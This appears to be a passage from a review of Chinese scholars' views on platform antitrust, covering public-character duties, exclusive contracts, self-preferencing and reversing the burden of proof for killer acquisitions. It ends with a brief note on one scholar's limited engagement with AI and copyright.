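One reason for calling them public is the economic idea of a public good, which people can use without leaving less for others and whose supplier cannot easily exclude anyone. Zhang Chenying thinks large platforms have some of these qualities and points to WeChat, which had more than 1.2 billion monthly accounts at the end of 2020. But WeChat can close an account, so it resembles a club with very cheap membership more than a public good such as street lighting.

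The comparison with government is more convincing. Platforms make rules for merchants, punish those who break them and settle disputes. Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, forbids counterfeits and misleading information much as unfair competition law does. Zhang Chenying also notes that transactions on Alibaba's platforms reached 7 trillion yuan in its 2020 financial year, more than the GDP of Zhejiang, the company's home province. This comparison exaggerates Alibaba's economic importance, because GDP counts only value added in production, while the transaction figure counts the full price of everything sold.

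Zhang Chenying would place "competitive duties" (竞争性义务) on platforms with a public character. Most would be prohibitions, and the competition authority would generally enforce them after the event. It would order a company to sell assets or close a business only if rules on conduct failed. Platforms should be open and neutral, but could still discriminate reasonably, for example to relieve congestion on a network.

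Yang and Zhang Chenying both give innovation great weight. Zhang puts the "dynamic" public interest in economic development ahead of the fair division of present gains. But Zhang begins an inquiry by asking whether the platform has a public character, because the duties depend on it, while Yang begins with the structure of competition and how well platforms match their users.

Yang's tests and Zhang Chenying's duty of openness could lead to different results in the same case. If 600 restaurants sign exclusive contracts and the smaller platform survives, Yang's tests would probably allow the contracts. Zhang's duty might still forbid them, because a platform with public character would be closing off part of the market. A duty is easier to enforce because nobody has to work out how many restaurants a rival needs, but it is also more likely to ban a harmless discount.

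### Merchants and small competitors

Competition between platforms does not always protect the businesses that sell through them. In *平台形态演变视域下垄断行为的异化与因应*, on how monopolistic conduct changes as platforms evolve, Hou Liyang (2024) describes three stages. Platforms first stored information, then let people exchange it, and later brought many kinds of business together in one "ecosystem". Hou thinks antitrust law can deal with conduct between platforms if it takes this development into account, but not with a platform that increases its own profits at merchants' expense by using its power to organise a market.

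If the larger delivery platform signed no exclusive contracts but opened its own restaurants and listed them first, independent restaurants would lose orders but the rival platform would lose nothing. Yang's second test would cover this only if "effective competition" also included competition among the restaurants on a platform. His abstract deals mainly with competition between platforms, so Hou's objection is serious.

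Hou would regulate platforms according to their type. Government would guide and supervise the internal rules of large platforms and forbid the very largest from favouring their own products. Hou would also reverse the burden of proof for "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a small one that might have become a competitor. The buyer would have to show that the purchase was harmless.

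Authorities can easily miss such purchases. Google, Amazon and Facebook made 299 acquisitions between 2008 and 2018, according to figures that Zhang Chenying cites, and many start-ups are too small for their purchase to require notification. Reversing the burden of proof would fit Yang's concern with dynamic efficiency, because an authority can rarely prove what a start-up would have invented. But it could discourage investors from funding start-ups they hope to sell.

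Yang's other known work on competition law since 2021 is the antitrust chapter of his 2025 book.

### Artificial intelligence

Yang has no known article, interview or case comment on artificial intelligence as of December 2026. He took part in one event on the subject, a lecture on intellectual property rights and generative AI that Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore gave at Peking University on 16 April 2024. Yang was one of three commentators, according to Peking University Law School's *Simon Chesterman* (2024). The invitation does not show what he thinks about AI-generated content, training data or fair use, or whether he has decided to write about them.

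Yang's colleague Yi Jiming argued in *大模型语料训练合理使用问题研究* (2024) that fair use should generally cover the training of AI models.
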